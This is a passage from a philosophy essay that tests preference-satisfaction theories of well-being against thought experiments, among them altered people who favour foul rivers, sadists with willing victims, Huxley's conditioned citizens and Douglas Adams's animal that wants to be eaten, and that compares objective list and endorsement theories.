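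Rashdall's position is more plausible, but it limits what critics of B* can say. If clean rivers have some limited value, A is better than B* when their people are equally satisfied. But whoever altered the people of B* could make them even more satisfied, and at some point B* would be the better universe.

### Sadists with willing victims

Clean water may seem too minor a good to test welfarism, so we can consider universes that disturb people more. We can then ask whether each would still seem bad if its inhabitants had the same lives but no designer.

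Smart thought that in all actual cases, the effects of sadism give us enough reason to abhor it. To exclude those effects, he imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are being tormented and delights in it. Smart preferred this universe to one with no sentient beings at all, since the sadist is happy and can't harm anyone. On the standard preference view, though, the sadist isn't so well off, because he wants real people to suffer and no one else exists.

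Now suppose that the sadists have real victims, and the victims want to be hurt. Satisfying everyone in this universe is harder than it looks. Many sadists want unwilling victims, so willing ones would frustrate that preference. And if being in agony consists partly in wanting it to stop, any victim in agony also has a frustrated preference. Everyone gets what they want only if the sadists are content to hurt people who welcome it and the victims feel something they don't want to end.

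Described this way, the universe is less horrible. It might resemble a boxing club whose members enjoy both giving and taking punches. The sadists' character may still seem wrong, if they would go on hitting people who begged them to stop, or the history may seem wrong, if they made their victims want to be hurt. If neither is the case, a preference theorist can reasonably say that the universe is good for its inhabitants. An objective list theorist could insist that broken bones are bad even for people who enjoy having them broken, but would then have to explain why, if the injuries never stop anyone from doing anything else they want to do.

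### Huxley's contented citizens

In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, a world government grows human embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes. Technicians deprive the lower-caste embryos of oxygen to limit their intelligence. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers, and recorded lessons teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste. Adults have easy work, casual sex and a pleasant drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says the citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

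Mond exaggerates when he says that people in *Brave New World* get what they want. Several characters are lonely or in love with someone they can't have, and people who always had what they wanted would hardly need so much soma. A preference theorist can therefore criticise the society as Huxley describes it. But if the conditioning worked perfectly, she couldn't criticise it on behalf of its citizens.

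Much of what remains wrong is how the rulers made the citizens. They damaged them as embryos, before they could want anything, to keep society stable. The arguments against Arneson's pill don't cover this, because the embryos had no attachments to lose. We can still say that the rulers wronged them by deciding, for somebody else's convenience, who they would become. A preference theorist can make this moral complaint about the rulers without claiming that the citizens are badly off.

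We can test whether the lives themselves are also part of the problem by imagining an island whose people have always been like this. Nobody conditioned them, and they have no rulers. They spend their days on simple tasks and light entertainment, never love anyone deeply, and don't wonder about anything. Many readers will think that these people are missing something. The island's history can't explain this reaction, because it is innocent, and neither can foul or ugly surroundings, since the island may be lovely. The complaint is that these lives are less good for the people who live them. Anyone who makes it has to reject the preference view of well-being, because giving up welfarism isn't enough.

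### An animal that wants to be eaten

Douglas Adams included a similar case in his 1980 comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A large animal, bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so, comes to the table and recommends parts of its body to the diners. Arthur Dent, a traveller from Earth, is revolted and asks for a salad. His companion Zaphod thinks eating this one is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

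Zaphod's comparison is hard to fault. An ordinary cow would struggle to get away, but this animal is eager to be eaten, so eating it frustrates none of its preferences. The breeders also took nothing from it, because it never had other wishes.

The breeders could instead have produced an animal that wanted to live, and it might have enjoyed many more years. Even for the animal that wants to be eaten, an early death may be a loss on a theory that adds up satisfactions. Suppose being eaten is worth 100 to it and each year in a field would be worth 20. If it would be just as glad to be eaten ten years later, dying today deprives it of 200. A preference theorist can therefore say that Arthur should let it live longer first, unless it wants above all to be eaten today.

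If we remove that loss by supposing the animal is old and would die tonight anyway, most of what remains of the objection concerns the breeders and the diners. The breeders made a creature whose deepest wish suits their customers, and Arthur may not want to be the kind of person who eats someone he has just been talking to. Neither point implies that the animal's life is bad for it, so the example is a weaker objection to the preference view than Huxley's.

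### Theories on which some things are worth having

Critics who think the islanders are badly off need a different theory of well-being. An objective list theorist can say that the islanders' lives lack knowledge and love. To rank A above B*, her list must also include something that clean rivers provide, such as health or contact with natural beauty.

A strict endorsement theorist thinks that a life is good for someone only if it is worthwhile and she favours it. Bykvist, who lists Ronald Dworkin, Stephen Darwall, Richard Kraut and Parfit among recent defenders of such theories, explains that the worth in question may be moral, religious, intellectual, aesthetic or athletic. The table applies the theories to the four river universes, including C, where the rivers are clean but people want them foul. It assumes that only clean rivers are worth having, and shows whether the rivers are good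 for the inhabitants:

| Universe | Preference view | Objective list | Strict endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean and favoured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: foul and disfavoured | No | No | No |
| B*: foul and favoured | Yes | No | No |
| C: clean and disfavoured | No | Yes | No |

Both alternatives to the preference view break the tie between A and B*. The objective list theorist then has to defend her verdict that the rivers in C are good for people who can't stand them, which is the kind of alienation Railton objected to. The strict endorsement theorist avoids this problem but has trouble with the case where someone cleans the rivers of B*. The people lose something they love and get something they loathe, but the theory implies only that they have gone from one universe that isn't good for them to another.

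A more flexible theorist could weight satisfaction by worth, as Forrester does. If clean rivers have a weight of 1 and foul ones a weight of 0.5, A scores 8 and B* scores 4. C scores −6, so cleaning the rivers of B* would harm its people. Bykvist also mentions endorsement theorists who hold that the most important parts of a person's good require her endorsement, but that excellence has some value for her even without it.

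All of these theorists need an account of how things can have worth that doesn't come from preferences. Susan Wolf's argument about art, which Bramble discusses, offers some support for one. She thinks encountering great works seems to do us more good than it could if they mattered only because they pleased us or satisfied our desires. On her view, they are good for us partly because they are good independently of us. This is plausible for a great novel, but less so for a river, especially if the altered people of B* have bodies that thrive on foul water.

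Endorsement theories also face Bykvist's question about whose preferences count, because they usually use preferences to rank lives that are equally worthwhile. Suppose fishing and rowing are equally worth doing, and someone turns a village of contented anglers into equally contented rowers. The villagers' new lives are as good for them as their old ones. An endorsement theorist can say that altering people to love worthless things is bad for them, but she needs another objection to altering them to love different good things.

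### Whether our dislike is only a preference

A subjectivist can accept that we recoil from B* and from Huxley's society and still deny that their inhabitants are badly off. Our dislike is itself a preference. We can act on it when we choose which universe to bring about, just as we can act on a preference for a quiet street when we choose where to live, but it needn't be evidence of how well other people's lives go.

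Smart's method of comparing universes allows for this. He asks a humane and benevolent person to imagine the total consequences of two acts and say which she prefers, and he admits that such attitudes can't be proved. But he asks her to judge out of concern for everyone's happiness, so if the people of A and B* are equally happy and we still prefer A, we are judging by something other than benevolence.

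This reply explains why the people of B* would recoil from A just as strongly, and why neither side can argue the other out of its reaction. It also fits Arthur's refusal, because he can decline to eat the animal without thinking that he is doing it a favour. And it lets us choose A over B* when nobody yet lives in either. Once B* has inhabitants, our preference for clean rivers is a much worse reason to interfere, because satisfying it would harm them.

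But the reply doesn't capture what many people think about Huxley's citizens. Someone who dislikes opera can avoid it without feeling sorry for those who enjoy it. Readers of *Brave New World* do feel sorry for a man whose mind the technicians stunted, and they object on his behalf. The subjectivist can say that these readers are imagining his life while keeping their own love of books and freedom, which he doesn't have. That is probably true of some of them. Others know that he doesn't mind his condition, and they pity him partly because he is unable to mind it.

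Those readers can accept that their pity is a preference and still disagree with the subjectivist about the reason for it. They would prefer him to have had a different life because it would have been better for him. The subjectivist has to show that this reason is mistaken, and pointing out that it comes with a preference doesn't do that. Her own conviction that people benefit from getting what they want could also be said to come with a preference. So her reply shows that the preference view is compatible with disliking these universes, but it gives someone who already thinks their inhabitants are missing out no reason to reconsider.
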